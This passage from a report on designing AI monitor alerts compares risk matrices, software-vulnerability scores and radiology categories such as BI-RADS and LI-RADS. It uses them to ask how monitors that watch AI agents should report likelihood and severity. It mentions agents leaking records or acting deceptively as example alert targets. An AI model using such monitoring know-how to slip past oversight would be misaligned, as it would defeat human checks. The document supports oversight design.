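Cox also proved that only one colour scheme for a three-by-three grid meets three modest conditions. Every risk in the top band must be greater than every risk in the bottom band, a small change must not move a risk from the bottom band to the top, and equal risks must get the same colour, at least at the extremes. In that scheme, the whole bottom row and left column get the lowest priority, and only one corner gets the highest. If the rows divide likelihood evenly, alert B's 8% would put it in the bottom row,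 so it would get the lowest priority however many records leaked.

These errors may be less common in practice. In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) made a risk matrix for 12 infections that patients could catch from donated blood in Canada. The more severe infections were much rarer, which is the situation Cox warned about, but every infection in the middle band had a higher expected loss than any in the bottom band. Errors appeared only when the researchers added made-up infections that fitted the same trend. They spaced most of the categories by factors of ten, which probably helped.

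But the bottom band still covered a thousandfold range of expected loss, so it didn't help order the infections within it. Vatanpour and colleagues would keep matrices as one input to a decision. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, lists 24 problems with them and would replace them with fully quantitative methods. For AI alerts, Krisper's advice seems easier to follow, at least for likelihood. If a monitor already produces a calibrated probability, there is little reason to convert it to "high" or "low" before combining it with anything.

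A matrix can also mislead its readers. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments with 2,699 people, which found that matrices were not always better than plain text. When each level was several times greater than the last, people understood the matrix better with labels such as 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 than with 1 to 5.

Colour causes a separate problem. Cambridge's Winton Centre, where some of the same researchers worked, found that people preferred changes that moved a risk from one colour to another, and that highly numerate people were the most likely to have this preference. A reviewer might therefore choose a fix that turns a red alert amber instead of one that prevents more harm but leaves the alert red.

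### Combined scales for AI

OpenAI researchers used a combined scale to measure how harmful a model's unsafe responses were. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe its four levels roughly as follows:

- **Negligible:** the worst-case harm is low, or harm is extremely unlikely.
- **Low:** the worst-case harm is moderate, but the likelihood is low.
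- **Moderate:** the worst-case harm is moderate, and the likelihood is more than trivial.
- **High:** the worst-case harm is high, or a moderate or severe harm is very likely.

A severe but extremely unlikely harm fits both "negligible" and "high". Alert B would be "high" because a leak of customer records is severe. It would still be "high" if the probability rose from 8% to 95%, so a reviewer would learn almost nothing from the label about whether the leak was real.

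The model that assigns these levels considers likelihood and severity in separate steps, but it is instructed to output only the final level. Keeping the two intermediate judgments would have taken almost no extra effort.

The scale is easier to defend as Yuan and colleagues used it, to compare models over thousands of responses without having to decide what to do about any single one. On prompts about biological risks, for example, 42.7% of the unsafe responses from OpenAI's older o3 model were rated moderate or high, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5.

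*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) tested how much a combined score depends on its formula. It scored 13 open-source agents on deployment risk, based on factors such as how independently each agent can act, how powerful its tools are and how sensitive its data is. It then scored them again using a formula with different weights.

The two formulas ranked the 13 agents in a similar order (correlation 0.73) but gave the same label to only 6 of them (46%). Some of these matching labels could easily be due to chance, because the main formula used just two of the five labels for 12 of the agents.

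This test is small and rates whole agents instead of alerts, but it suggests that rankings can be more stable than labels when the formula changes. A rule such as "escalate everything marked high" would select different cases depending on which formula a developer chose. Dutta and Moharir recommend using the score for triage and having human reviewers help calibrate the labels.

### Three scores for software flaws

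Software security teams have years of experience with this problem, because they have separate systems for severity, likelihood and action.

CVSS, the 0-to-10 scale for software flaws, measures severity. FIRST, the organisation that maintains it, warns against using it to measure risk, but many people do. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 people who use CVSS at work and found that 59% used it to prioritize flaws and 56% used it in risk assessments. Only 55% used the optional scores that adjust for local conditions and for changes over time.

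In version 3 of CVSS, the basic formula adds two scores, one for how easy a flaw is to exploit and one for the damage an attack would do. Suppose anyone on the internet can easily use one flaw to read confidential data. It gets about 3.9 for ease and 3.6 for damage. A second flaw gives an attacker complete control, but only someone with an account and favourable conditions can exploit it, so it gets about 1.6 for ease and 5.9 for damage. Both flaws score 7.5. But CVSS also lists the inputs in a short code that can accompany the score, so an analyst who reads the code can see how the flaws differ.

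EPSS, also from FIRST, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen et al., 2026) examined 113 flaws in a model of a power grid's network. The median probability was 0.03 over 30 days, but would be 0.35 over a year if the monthly risk stayed constant. An AI alert must also state what event and period its probability refers to, because an 8% chance that records have already leaked is different from an 8% chance that they will leak this month.

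Koscinski and colleagues criticise EPSS because, of 1,226 flaws on the US government's list of known exploited flaws, only 19.9% had ever reached a score of 0.5 before they joined the list. That is a good reason not to use 0.5 as a cut-off, but it doesn't show that the scores are badly calibrated, since even with well-calibrated scores, we would expect attackers to exploit some low-scoring flaws.

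SSVC gives an action instead of a number. An analyst answers questions about whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, how much control it gives them, whether they can automate the attack, and how much the affected system matters to the organisation and the public. The answers lead to one of four instructions: Track, Track* (watch more closely), Attend (tell supervisors and fix it sooner than usual) or Act (tell the leadership and fix it as soon as possible). Radiology's BI-RADS categories also come with recommended actions.

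A recommended action is easier to follow than a score, but the right action depends on local facts. Koscinski's team rated 13 exploited flaws as if the affected system were of low, medium or high importance. All 13 were rated "Act" at high importance, 8 at medium and none at low. The vendor of an AI monitor often won't know how important a customer's system is, so it may be poorly placed to choose the action.

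### What happens when teams compare or merge the scores

Koscinski and colleagues applied CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and a fourth system to 600 flaws in Microsoft products. Each pair of systems agreed about as often as chance would produce (kappas between −0.01 and 0.03), and only five flaws were in the top 100 of all four. The systems measure different things, so their disagreement doesn't mean that any of them is bad. A severe flaw that attackers ignore should score high on one and low on another.

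A single score may not produce a usable ranking. So many software flaws had the same CVSS score that a "top 20" list contained 198 flaws once ties were included.

Hellsten and colleagues suggest merging the systems into one priority score:

priority = CVSS × (SSVC ÷ 10) × (1 + EPSS)

Hellsten and colleagues convert SSVC's actions to numbers, from 2 for "Track" to 10 for "Act". With their formula, going from no chance of exploitation to certainty only doubles the priority, while going from "Track" to "Act" multiplies it by five. By contrast, the expected loss from a harm with no chance of happening is zero. They acknowledge that the choice of numbers is subjective and that nobody has validated the formula. Koscinski and colleagues advise against simply averaging or combining scores, and recommend that each organisation interpret them using what it knows about its own systems.

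### Do people assign the same severity?

Errors in severity ratings carry over into any combined priority. Wunder and colleagues asked their 196 CVSS users to rate four flaws each. One participant wrote, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." One input to the rating is whether an attack can spread beyond the flawed component. For every flaw where the researchers examined this input, about 60% of users chose one answer and 40% the other.

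Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of the same flaws again. Of these, 68% moved at least one flaw to a different severity level, such as from medium to high. Depending on the flaw, 34% to 56% of them changed their rating.

The researchers deliberately chose types of flaw and inputs that experts often argue about, so ordinary ratings may be more consistent. But these flaws were common, and years of experience with CVSS made no difference to accuracy. People who consulted the official documents while rating did better, although about 30% of participants had never read them.

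One participant disliked the formula's score and changed an input until the result was low enough. A reviewer or developer could do the same with a combined priority for AI alerts, and anyone who saw only the final number could not tell.

### Keeping the two facts separate

Programs that scan code for security flaws often report severity and confidence separately. Bandit, a free scanner for Python code, rates each finding as low, medium or high on both. CodeQL, GitHub's scanner, gives each type of check a severity and a separate precision rating, which reflects the check's PPV.

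Reporting likelihood and severity in separate fields still requires a sensible rule for sorting alerts. Bandit lets developers set a minimum level for each field, and a developer who hid all low-confidence findings would miss any like alert B. The people who wrote each Bandit check also chose its confidence level, so "high" does not correspond to a measured frequency.

Doctors who run drug trials record a similar pair of facts separately. In cancer trials, they grade a patient's illness or injury from 1 (mild) to 5 (death), using criteria from the US National Cancer Institute. They also record how likely it is that the drug caused it, from "unrelated" to "definite". A fatal heart attack is grade 5 even if the doctor thinks the drug had nothing to do with it.

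This separation preserves evidence that a combined score could destroy. A doctor who sees one heart attack may be unable to tell whether the drug caused it. But if 12 patients on the drug have heart attacks and only 2 on the placebo do, there is good reason to suspect the drug. If each doctor had lowered the severity grade because the drug probably wasn't the cause, the pattern would have been much harder to see. Likewise, several alerts about the same agent, each with a likelihood of 8%, might together justify an investigation, but a reviewer could miss the need for one if the monitor had marked each alert "low". The comparison is imperfect because the doctors know that the patient is ill and doubt only the cause, whereas a reviewer may doubt that anything happened at all.

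Drug companies still have to set priorities. Under international guidelines, they notify regulators of unexpected suspected reactions within 7 days if the reaction is fatal or life-threatening, and within 15 days if it is serious in some other way. The deadline depends on severity and suspected cause, but both stay in the record, so a regulator who disagrees with the company's judgment can work out a different deadline.

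## How do radiology's reporting categories work?

Radiologists in the United States must summarize each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, with one of a few standard phrases, such as "benign" or "suspicious". They usually use BI-RADS, the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System, which gives each phrase a number and a recommended action, and gives most of them a probability of cancer. Most of the numbers rank only how strongly the radiologist suspects cancer, not how serious the cancer would be.

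### Why radiologists standardized their reports

Mammography became much more common in the 1980s, and other doctors often struggled to use the reports. Burnside, Sickles and colleagues (2009) recount in *The ACR BI-RADS® Experience* that the American Medical Association complained of unintelligible descriptions and unclear recommendations. The American College of Radiology (ACR), a professional body, started a committee on the problem in 1988 and published the first edition of BI-RADS in 1993. Several of the people who wrote the article helped develop BI-RADS, so their account is friendly to it.

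BI-RADS combines a vocabulary for describing what is on the image, a set of final categories tied to recommended actions, and an audit that compares radiologists' categories with what later happened to the patients.

The committee chose words that had helped radiologists tell cancers from harmless findings. In early tests, one with 150 cases and six radiologists, a checklist of such features brought general radiologists up to the level of mammography specialists. Later editions replaced words that didn't help. For example, calcium specks described as "pleomorphic" were no more likely to mean cancer than suspicious specks in general. The 2003 edition split the term in two, and the new terms separated higher-risk specks from lower-risk ones.

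Some radiologists thought BI-RADS was a mistake. A 1994 editorial argued that "expertise is the heart of the problem, not terminology". Two of the developers of BI-RADS replied that standard terms encourage orderly thinking, and that without them nobody could collect the data that radiologists need to improve.

The critic was right that a vocabulary can't make a radiologist notice a tumour. But the developers had the better argument about measurement, because auditors can't count how often suspicious findings are cancer if every radiologist uses a different word for "suspicious". Similarly, a standard alert format wouldn't make a poor AI monitor more accurate, but it would make the monitor's poor accuracy easier to detect.

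### The 1999 rule

Congress passed a law on mammography standards in 1992 and left the details to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA's *Quality Mammography Standards* (1997), which took effect on 28 April 1999, required every mammogram report to include an overall assessment in approved words.

FDA's *MQSA Alternative Standard #11* reproduces the original list of categories: negative, benign, probably benign, suspicious, and highly suggestive of malignancy. A radiologist who couldn't yet decide had to write "Incomplete: Need additional imaging evaluation" and explain why. In 2003 the FDA approved another category for cancers that a biopsy had already confirmed.

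The FDA explains these words without giving percentages. A suspicious finding, for example, has "a definite probability of being malignant", which could describe almost any risk. The rule also doesn't specify which findings belong in which category, as Imaging Technology News (2018) points out. Two clinics could therefore use "suspicious" for quite different risks and both obey the law.

Even the requirement to include an assessment took years to enforce. In an article for the FDA, Mourad explains that inspectors checked five randomly chosen reports and cited the clinic if any lacked an assessment. Among clinics whose worst violation was as serious as this one, 33% had a missing assessment in the 2000 fiscal year and 20% did by 2002.

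### The seven categories

The fifth edition, the American College of Radiology's *ACR BI-RADS® Atlas* (2013), sets out the categories as follows.

| Category | Meaning | Probability of cancer | Recommended action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Incomplete | Not given | Take more images or compare with earlier ones |
| 1 | Negative | Essentially 0% | Routine screening |
| 2 | Benign | Essentially 0% | Routine screening |
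| 3 | Probably benign | Above 0%, up to 2% | Look again, usually in six months |
| 4A | Low suspicion | Above 2%, up to 10% | Biopsy |
| 4B | Moderate suspicion | Above 10%, up to 50% | Biopsy |
| 4C | High suspicion | Above 50%, below 95% | Biopsy |
| 5 | Highly suggestive of cancer | 95% or more | Biopsy |
| 6 | Cancer already proven by biopsy | Not given | Surgery, when appropriate |

Categories 1 and 2 differ only in what the radiologist chooses to write down. A mammogram that shows a harmless cyst is category 2 if the radiologist describes the cyst and category 1 if the radiologist doesn't mention it.

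Category 3 has much stricter conditions than its name suggests. The radiologist should use it only after a full set of diagnostic images, and not for a finding that is new or has grown. Studies support it for three kinds of finding, including a solid mass with a clear outline and no calcium. Patients usually have repeat imaging until the finding has been stable for two or three years.

The boundary between categories 3 and 4 matters most to the patient, because it separates waiting from a biopsy. If doctors biopsied findings with a 2% chance of cancer, they would biopsy 49 harmless ones for every cancer. A 2% cut-off minimizes expected loss if delaying one cancer diagnosis by six months is about as bad as doing 49 unnecessary biopsies. The atlas supports the cut-off with studies of patients rather than this calculation, but any cut-off implies a judgment about how bad a delayed diagnosis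 is compared with an unnecessary biopsy.

A breast finding with the same 8% probability as alert B would be in category 4A. The recommended action for 4A is a biopsy, although its label, "low suspicion", might tempt a doctor to wait.

The subdivisions of category 4 don't change that action. The ACR introduced them as an option in 2003 and writes in its atlas that it hopes they will help patients and their doctors make informed decisions. Without them, "suspicious" covers probabilities of cancer from just over 2% to just under 95%. The FDA allows radiologists to add 4A, 4B or 4C to a report but still requires the word "suspicious", and a doctor who sees only that word learns very little about the probability.

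Category 5 also leads to a biopsy, but if that biopsy shows no cancer, doctors assume that the needle may have missed it and recommend another. The American College of Surgeons originally asked for the category so that women in places without image-guided biopsy could go straight to an operation, where surgeons would confirm the diagnosis and treat the cancer in one visit. Surgeons now rarely do this.

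This is a good reason to report high confidence even when it doesn't change the first action. If a reviewer checks an alert with a well-calibrated probability of 97% and finds nothing, they should probably look again before closing it.

### Suspicion is not danger

Categories 1 to 5 rank how likely a finding is to be cancer, not how dangerous the cancer would be. A small, slow-growing tumour with a typical appearance could be category 5, while an aggressive one that looks almost harmless could be 4A. A patient comparing the two categories might easily conclude that the slow-growing tumour was more dangerous.

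The audit also counts two very different diseases as cancer: invasive tumours and ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts. Some DCIS might never cause harm, and researchers are testing whether women with low-risk cases can safely have regular checks instead of surgery. Minichetti, Cereser and colleagues (2026), in *BI-RADS v2025*, note that BI-RADS doesn't yet include this option because there is too little long-term evidence.

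A single scale of suspicion can guide action in breast imaging because nearly all the categories concern whether the patient has breast cancer. The harm from cancer varies, but little enough that the ACR can recommend a biopsy for any probability above 2%. An AI monitor may look for everything from formatting errors to leaked records, so a company that copied categories 1 to 5 would still have to report severity separately.

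The categories don't measure urgency either, though the FDA has attached deadlines to some of them. Under the 1999 rule, clinics had 30 days to send results, but they had to try to tell the patient and her doctor as soon as possible if the assessment was "suspicious" or "highly suggestive of malignancy".

Categories 0 and 6 are not on the scale of suspicion. Category 0 means that the radiologist can't give a final assessment yet, and category 6 means that the diagnosis was known before the scan. The atlas includes numbers for use by computers, but a program that sorted patients by number would put category 0 last, behind women with normal mammograms, even though radiologists mostly use it when a screening mammogram shows something that needs a closer look. The Google software kit that fills in missing scores with 0 creates much the same problem.

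An incomplete assessment also needs a deadline. If a radiologist is waiting for old images from another clinic, the atlas requires a tracking system that guarantees a final assessment within 30 days, even if the images never arrive. The atlas lets clinics that can't guarantee this avoid using category 0 for this purpose. Without a deadline, an alert marked "unable to assess" could go unresolved just as easily.

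### Two repairs in the fifth edition

Before 2013, each category came with a fixed recommendation, which could influence the category a doctor chose. Category 3, for example, meant that a finding was probably benign and the patient should wait six months. Ulrich Bick, a radiologist in Berlin, told a conference that when an anxious patient wanted a biopsy instead, doctors had to decide whether to raise the finding to category 4 to match the biopsy (AuntMinnie, *New BI-RADS uncouples assessment and management*, 2014).

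Relabelling findings makes the audit misleading. Suppose 30 of a radiologist's 100 category 4 findings prove to be cancer, a positive predictive value (PPV) of 30%. If the radiologist also puts 50 probably benign findings in category 4 just to get them biopsied, and one is cancer, the PPV falls to 31 out of 150, or 21%. The radiologist would appear to have become worse at judging suspicious findings, even though their judgment had not changed.

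The preface to the American College of Radiology's *ACR BI-RADS® Atlas* solves this by letting radiologists separate the assessment from the recommended action. A radiologist can now assign category 3 to a finding and still recommend a biopsy. The standard recommendations remain the default, which is probably wise because most patients don't need an exception. An AI monitor or a human reviewer should likewise be able to recommend early action on an alert instead of inflating the probability, as many of the weather forecasters did.

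The other fix concerned breast density. Dense tissue can hide small tumours, so radiologists report how dense the breasts are as well as whether they see signs of cancer. They used to number the density classes from 1 to 4, so a "3" could mean either fairly dense breasts or a probably benign finding. The fifth edition changed the density classes to letters, from a to d, with the stated aim of avoiding confusion with the numbered assessment categories.

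It also dropped percentages from the density classes. The previous edition had defined each class as a quarter of the range, such as 25% to 50% dense tissue, which was expected to make radiologists spread their ratings more evenly. But data from nearly 3.9 million screening mammograms between 1996 and 2008 show that radiologists kept putting about 10% of women in each of the end classes and 40% in each of the middle ones. Printing a range beside a word helped people understand climate reports, but putting a range in a manual evidently doesn't ensure that the people who write reports will follow it.

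The FDA has kept density separate as well. When it revised its rules, one person suggested adding the assessment "Normal but dense", and another suggested "Benign with technical limitation". The FDA rejected both in *Mammography Quality Standards Act* (2023), explaining that the assessment should give only the radiologist's conclusion and that limitations belong elsewhere in the report. Similarly, if an AI monitor couldn't read an agent's chain of thought, a separate field could record that limitation without changing the probability.

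### What changed in 2025

The ACR released its next revision, BI-RADS v2025, on 1 December 2025. The numbered categories and their probability bands stayed the same, but category 0 now has two versions, one for patients who need more images and one for patients whose radiologist only needs to see earlier images.

The old wording combined the two. In Radiology Business' *ACR outlines key changes in the new BI-RADS guidelines* (2025), the ACR's chief executive, Dana Smetherman, said that the wording could confuse patients and might make their doctors think the patients had to come back. The FDA had already split its own category, effective September 2024. A reviewer would benefit from the same distinction, because giving the monitor the rest of the log and running another test are jobs for different people.

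Minichetti and colleagues also say that radiologists should immediately assign category 4 or 5, rather than category 0, to a finding that already looks suspicious. The 2013 atlas had discouraged radiologists from using categories 4 and 5 for screening mammograms, partly because doing so could interfere with the audit.

Radiologists can now subdivide category 4 for breast MRI scans as well. In the studies that Minichetti and colleagues cite, 2.5% to 14.2% of 4A findings were cancer, compared with 21.4% to 41.2% for 4B and 77.2% to 83.3% for 4C. The subcategories are fairly well calibrated, although the highest figure for 4A exceeds its 10% ceiling.

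The American College of Radiology's *ACR BI-RADS® v2025 Manual* (2025) lists many smaller changes to the vocabulary, some of which replace a presumed cause with a description of what the radiologist can see. For example, "milk of calcium" is now "layering", after the way the calcium settles inside a cyst. Similarly, an alert might say that an agent "sent a file to an outside address" rather than that it committed "data theft", which assumes a motive.

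Category 6 no longer assumes that the patient will have surgery. It now recommends follow-up with a surgeon or cancer specialist and treatment that is "usually surgery". The audit also tracks outcomes for patients whose first assessment was category 3, so clinics can check whether findings rated probably benign were in fact benign.

### Lungs, livers and prostates

The ACR has since helped create similar systems for other organs, and they differ in how they handle problems that don't fit on a scale of suspicion.

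Lung-RADS, for lung cancer screening, resembles BI-RADS. Its categories run from 1 (negative) to 4 (suspicious), with 0 for incomplete scans, and each has a recommended next step. A chest scan also shows the heart, major blood vessels and part of the abdomen. If the radiologist finds something important other than lung cancer, such as a bulging aorta, they add an "S" after the number. A patient with a result of "2S" has no suspicious lung finding but may still have a serious problem. The S doesn't show what the problem is, so the doctor has to read the rest of the report.

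LI-RADS is for people at high risk of hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common type of liver cancer. Its scale runs from LR-1 (definitely benign) to LR-5 (definitely hepatocellular carcinoma). Findings that look malignant but might be a different cancer go in a separate category, LR-M, because a low number would make them look harmless and a high one would wrongly suggest hepatocellular carcinoma. This separates uncertainty about whether a finding is malignant from uncertainty about which disease it is.

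PI-RADS, used for MRI scans of the prostate, rates the likelihood of "clinically significant" cancer from 1 to 5. It focuses on these cancers, defined by features such as how aggressive the cells are, because many prostate cancers grow too slowly to cause harm. This makes the score more useful for deciding on a biopsy, but it also means the score combines likelihood with severity. Some findings get a 5 instead of a 4 because they are larger or have spread beyond the prostate, which is also a sign of a more dangerous cancer. PI-RADS doesn't recommend an action for each score.

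None of these scales shows how quickly a radiologist must contact another doctor. In 2014, an ACR working group proposed three classes of "actionable findings" for this purpose, based on whether the doctor has to be told within minutes, hours or days. A collapsed lung that is putting pressure on the heart belongs in the first class, an abscess in the abdomen in the second, and a lung nodule that might be cancer in the third. The cancer could also kill the patient, but a few days' delay is unlikely to make much difference.

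## Did standardized categories make radiologists agree more?

Standardized categories probably made radiologists agree more, but only a little. The few direct comparisons mostly found small gains in agreement, some of which could be due to chance. BI-RADS categories sorted findings well by their risk of cancer, even when radiologists often chose different categories for the same finding.

Most studies measure how well radiologists agree when using a system, which doesn't show whether they would agree less without it. For example, 21 radiologists in Catalonia had a training session on BI-RADS and read 100 mammograms. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Study: Improve training to cut variable breast screening results*, the researchers didn't measure agreement before and after the session, so they couldn't tell whether it had helped.

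### How well do radiologists agree?

In 2000, Wendie Berg and colleagues reported that five radiologists using BI-RADS all agreed on what to do about 47 of 86 breast lesions (areas of abnormal tissue), or 55%. Requiring all five to agree is a strict test. If each radiologist independently took the usual view 89% of the time, all five would agree on about 56% of lesions.

In *BI-RADS lexicon for US and mammography*, Lazarus, Mainiero and colleagues (2006) had five breast radiologists assign categories to 94 lesions, 30 of which were cancers. The kappa for the final category was only 0.28. The radiologists agreed much better on some of the details, such as a lesion's shape on ultrasound (0.66). Lazarus and colleagues call agreement on the terminology "good", which is fair for shape but overstates agreement on the final category.

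The categories still separated high-risk lesions from low-risk ones. The table pools the ratings of all five radiologists.

| Category | Ratings | Ratings of cancers | Share that were cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4A | 102 | 6 | 6% |
| 4B | 110 | 17 | 15% |
| 4C | 91 | 48 | 53% |
| 5 | 78 | 71 | 91% |

The rates for all three subcategories of category 4 fall within the ranges in the American College of Radiology's 2013 atlas, and the rate for category 5 is slightly below the atlas's 95% minimum.

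The cancer rate may not keep falling at the bottom of the scale. If every radiologist rated every lesion, another 89 ratings fell outside categories 4 and 5, and 8 of them (9%) were of cancers, slightly above the rate in 4A. These numbers are small. Every lesion in the study had also looked worrying enough for a biopsy, so ordinary "probably benign" findings are much less likely to be cancer.

### How a scale can work when its users disagree

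Cancer rates can rise steadily from one category to the next even when radiologists often disagree. Suppose 100 lesions each have a 5% chance of being cancer, another 100 each have a 20% chance, and another 100 each have an 80% chance. Each radiologist puts 70% of each group in the right category (low, medium or high) and the rest in a neighbouring one.

The "low" category then contains 70 of the lesions with a 5% chance of cancer and 15 of those with a 20% chance, so about 8% of its lesions are cancer. The rate is 30% for "medium" and 69% for "high". But two radiologists working independently would choose the same category for only 56.5% of the lesions. Chance agreement is 34.8%, so kappa is 0.33.

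The cancer rate in a category is an average over many lesions, so a modest number of misplaced lesions doesn't change it much. Kappa measures the radiologists' agreement lesion by lesion, which is closer to what matters to a patient. In this example, a woman whose lesion has an 80% chance of being cancer still has a 30% chance of getting a "medium" report.

Disagreement also makes the categories less informative. Perfect sorting would give cancer rates of 5%, 20% and 80%, but putting lesions in the wrong category moves the lowest and highest rates towards the middle. The same could happen to AI alerts. Alerts that a company's reviewers mark "high" might be real far more often than those they mark "low", even though what happens to any one alert still depends on who opens it.

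Some disagreements are harmless, but the basic version of kappa counts them all equally. A disagreement between 4A and 4B lowers the score as much as one between 2 and 5, although 4A and 4B both lead to a biopsy. People can also agree better on an action than on a label. *Experiences with a self-test for Dutch breast screening radiologists* reports that radiologists' agreement about which women to recall was satisfactory, but their agreement on BI-RADS categories needed to improve.

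### Some findings are harder to agree on

How much radiologists agree depends heavily on what they are looking for. In *Inter-reader Variability in the Use of BI-RADS Descriptors for Suspicious Findings*, ten academic breast radiologists from five medical centres described 250 lesions that earlier radiologists had put in category 4 or 5. Kappa was 0.82 for the presence of calcium specks and 0.67 for the presence of a mass. It was 0.28 for architectural distortion, where the tissue looks pulled out of shape, and 0.09 for an asymmetry visible in just one view.

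All ten radiologists used the same vocabulary, so sharing terms evidently doesn't make people interpret an image the same way. Those with at least ten years in practice agreed no better than the others. Reviewers of AI alerts might likewise agree easily on whether an agent sent a file, but not on whether it was "acting deceptively".

Agreement was also uneven in liver imaging. *A multicenter assessment of interreader reliability of LI-RADS* (Hong, Chernyak and colleagues, 2023) compared readings of scans from 484 patients. The intraclass correlation was 0.68 for the main LI-RADS scale but 0.46 for LR-M, the category for possible other cancers. This measure counts near misses as partial agreement, so it isn't comparable with a basic kappa.

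Radiologists in the study also agreed more with each other than with the radiologists who had read the scans in ordinary practice. On whether a finding was probably malignant, the correlation was 0.63 among the study radiologists and 0.53 between the two groups. Studies may therefore overstate how much radiologists agree in ordinary practice.

AuntMinnie's *LI-RADS CT/MRI liver malignancy features show high interreader agreement* describes a 2026 meta-analysis by Jung and colleagues of the secondary features that radiologists use to adjust a LI-RADS category. Readers generally agreed more on features that suggest cancer than on those that suggest a harmless explanation.

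### With and without fixed criteria

Barth and colleagues (2016), in *Reliability, Validity, and Reader Acceptance of LI-RADS*, tested whether LI-RADS improves agreement by having four radiologists assess 104 liver findings with and without it. In one session the radiologists used LI-RADS, which has fixed criteria for each category. In another they rated the likelihood of liver cancer from 1 to 5 on overall impression alone.

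Kappa was 0.44 with LI-RADS and 0.35 without it. The 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly (0.37 to 0.52 and 0.27 to 0.43), and Barth and colleagues describe the agreement as similar, with a tendency in favour of LI-RADS. Agreement was higher with LI-RADS for five of the six pairs of radiologists, so a small improvement is plausible. The two methods were about equally accurate, with AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.86.

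Four radiologists scored a 1.5-centimetre tumour that was later confirmed as cancer when the removed liver was examined. On overall impression, one gave it a 2, one a 3 and two a 4. With LI-RADS, three gave it a 4 and one a 5, so the fixed criteria brought their scores closer together and closer to the correct diagnosis. But for a harmless 8-millimetre nodule, the two methods produced the same amount of agreement.

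Both methods in this experiment produced a number from 1 to 5, so the experiment tests the fixed criteria and can't show how either method compares with free text.

Fixed criteria can also lead all radiologists to miss the same cancers. *Classifying CT/MR findings in patients with suspicion of hepatocellular carcinoma* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) compared LI-RADS with an impression scale on 281 liver nodules. Agreement between readers was moderate overall, with kappas of 0.47 and 0.52. Radiologists detected 72.1% of the cancers with LI-RADS, compared with 92.8% on impression, but they correctly cleared 97.3% of the nodules that were not liver cancer, compared with 71.2%.

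The two scales also used the same number for different things. A nodule that scored 4 on one scale often got a different score on the other, and the kappa for that score was only 0.11 to 0.19. A company that changed the criteria for its alert levels but kept the same numbers would similarly confuse reviewers, who would have to relearn how often a level 4 alert is real.

The results for the prostate are even closer. Costa, Passoni and colleagues (2018), in *Diagnostic utility of a likert scale versus qualitative descriptors*, tested whether radiologists could tell from an MRI scan that a tumour had grown beyond the gland. Agreement between the radiologists was practically the same with an impression scale (kappa 0.52) and with fixed criteria (kappa 0.55).

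### Structured reports and calculated categories

The closest comparison between free text and a form comes from heart scans. Vargas (2015), in *US perspective*, describes a study in which reporting software made radiologists state which coronary arteries were affected. Agreement on the number of significantly narrowed arteries improved. This is a good argument for required fields, because people filling in a form have to answer the same specific questions, whereas two people writing free text may leave different things out.

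Some high kappas measure agreement about the quality of reports, not about what the images show. In *Structured reporting enhances diagnostic quality in periapical dental radiographs*, two dentists rated dental X-ray reports on qualities such as clarity and trust. Their kappa was 0.380 for narrative reports and 0.947 for structured ones. They agreed that the structured reports were good, but they might still have disagreed about what the X-rays showed.

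A more ambitious approach is to have people describe what they see and let a program draw the conclusion. Baker and colleagues fed radiologists' descriptions of breast lesions into a neural network, which significantly reduced the variation between radiologists. Doctors had biopsied 60 lesions and found 23 cancers. Using the network, they would have found all 23 with 35 to 40 biopsies.

A calculated category can be worse than a person's judgment if the formula leaves out useful information. *Indeterminate CT reporting of adult acute appendicitis* (Siriphiphatcharoen, Kaewlai and colleagues, 2026) examined 983 reports by 39 radiologists on patients with suspected appendicitis. The radiologists' own conclusions were uncertain in 15.5% of cases. The researchers then applied a fixed formula to four signs: the appendix's width, its wall thickness, the brightness of its wall on the scan, and inflammation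 in the surrounding fat. The formula gave "possible" or "probable", rather than a clear yes or no, in 46.1% of cases.

Raising one cut-off from a width of 6 millimetres to 7 reduced that to 27.9%. The formula treated any sign that a radiologist hadn't mentioned as absent, which may have hurt its performance. Its middle grades were still useful because they separated less likely cases from more likely ones, which the radiologists' single "uncertain" group mixed together. With the 7-millimetre cut-off, 19% of the "possible" cases and 76% of the "probable" ones turned out to be appendicitis.

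### Does training help?

Training seems to help people who are new to a system. In *Does Training in the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System...* (2002), Bassett, Lewis, Berg and colleagues tested a one-day lecture course. Twenty-three practising doctors assessed 54 lesions before and after the course. Their agreement with a panel of three experts rose from a kappa of 0.31 to 0.45, and the 11 doctors retested two or three months later had kept most of the improvement.

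The doctors also recommended biopsies for more of the cancers (88% instead of 73%) and more of the harmless lesions (51% instead of 43%). With 19 cancers and 35 harmless lesions in the test, the average doctor recommended biopsies for about three more of each. The AUROC didn't change, so the course apparently taught doctors to biopsy at a lower level of suspicion, as the experts did, but not to tell cancers from harmless lesions any better. The lower cut-off can still be a benefit if the old one was too high.

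The experts were also an imperfect standard. AuntMinnie's *One-day BI-RADS course improves feature analysis in breast imaging* (2002) gives their kappa with each other as about 0.5 for most categories but only 0.04, hardly better than chance, for category 3, "probably benign". That category determines whether a patient waits or has a biopsy. About 13% of the trainees got worse after the course.

A larger Dutch study had less encouraging results. The Dutch screening programme had adopted BI-RADS to improve communication between specialists, then found that its radiologists differed widely in how they used the categories. Timmers, van Doorne-Nagtegaal and colleagues (2012), in *A dedicated BI-RADS training programme*, tested 55 of these radiologists on 30 mammograms before training and 30 different but comparable ones afterwards, so they couldn't improve by remembering the cases.

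| Group | Kappa with experts before training | Kappa with experts after training |
|---|---|---|
| 30 new screening radiologists | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| 25 experienced screening radiologists | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| All 55 | 0.44 | 0.48 |

Only the new radiologists' improvement was statistically significant. Training brought them up to about the level of their experienced colleagues, who didn't improve. If the people who review alerts are similar, a company should train them before they develop their own habits, and shouldn't expect training to raise kappa much above 0.5.

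### What "likely" means to the other doctor

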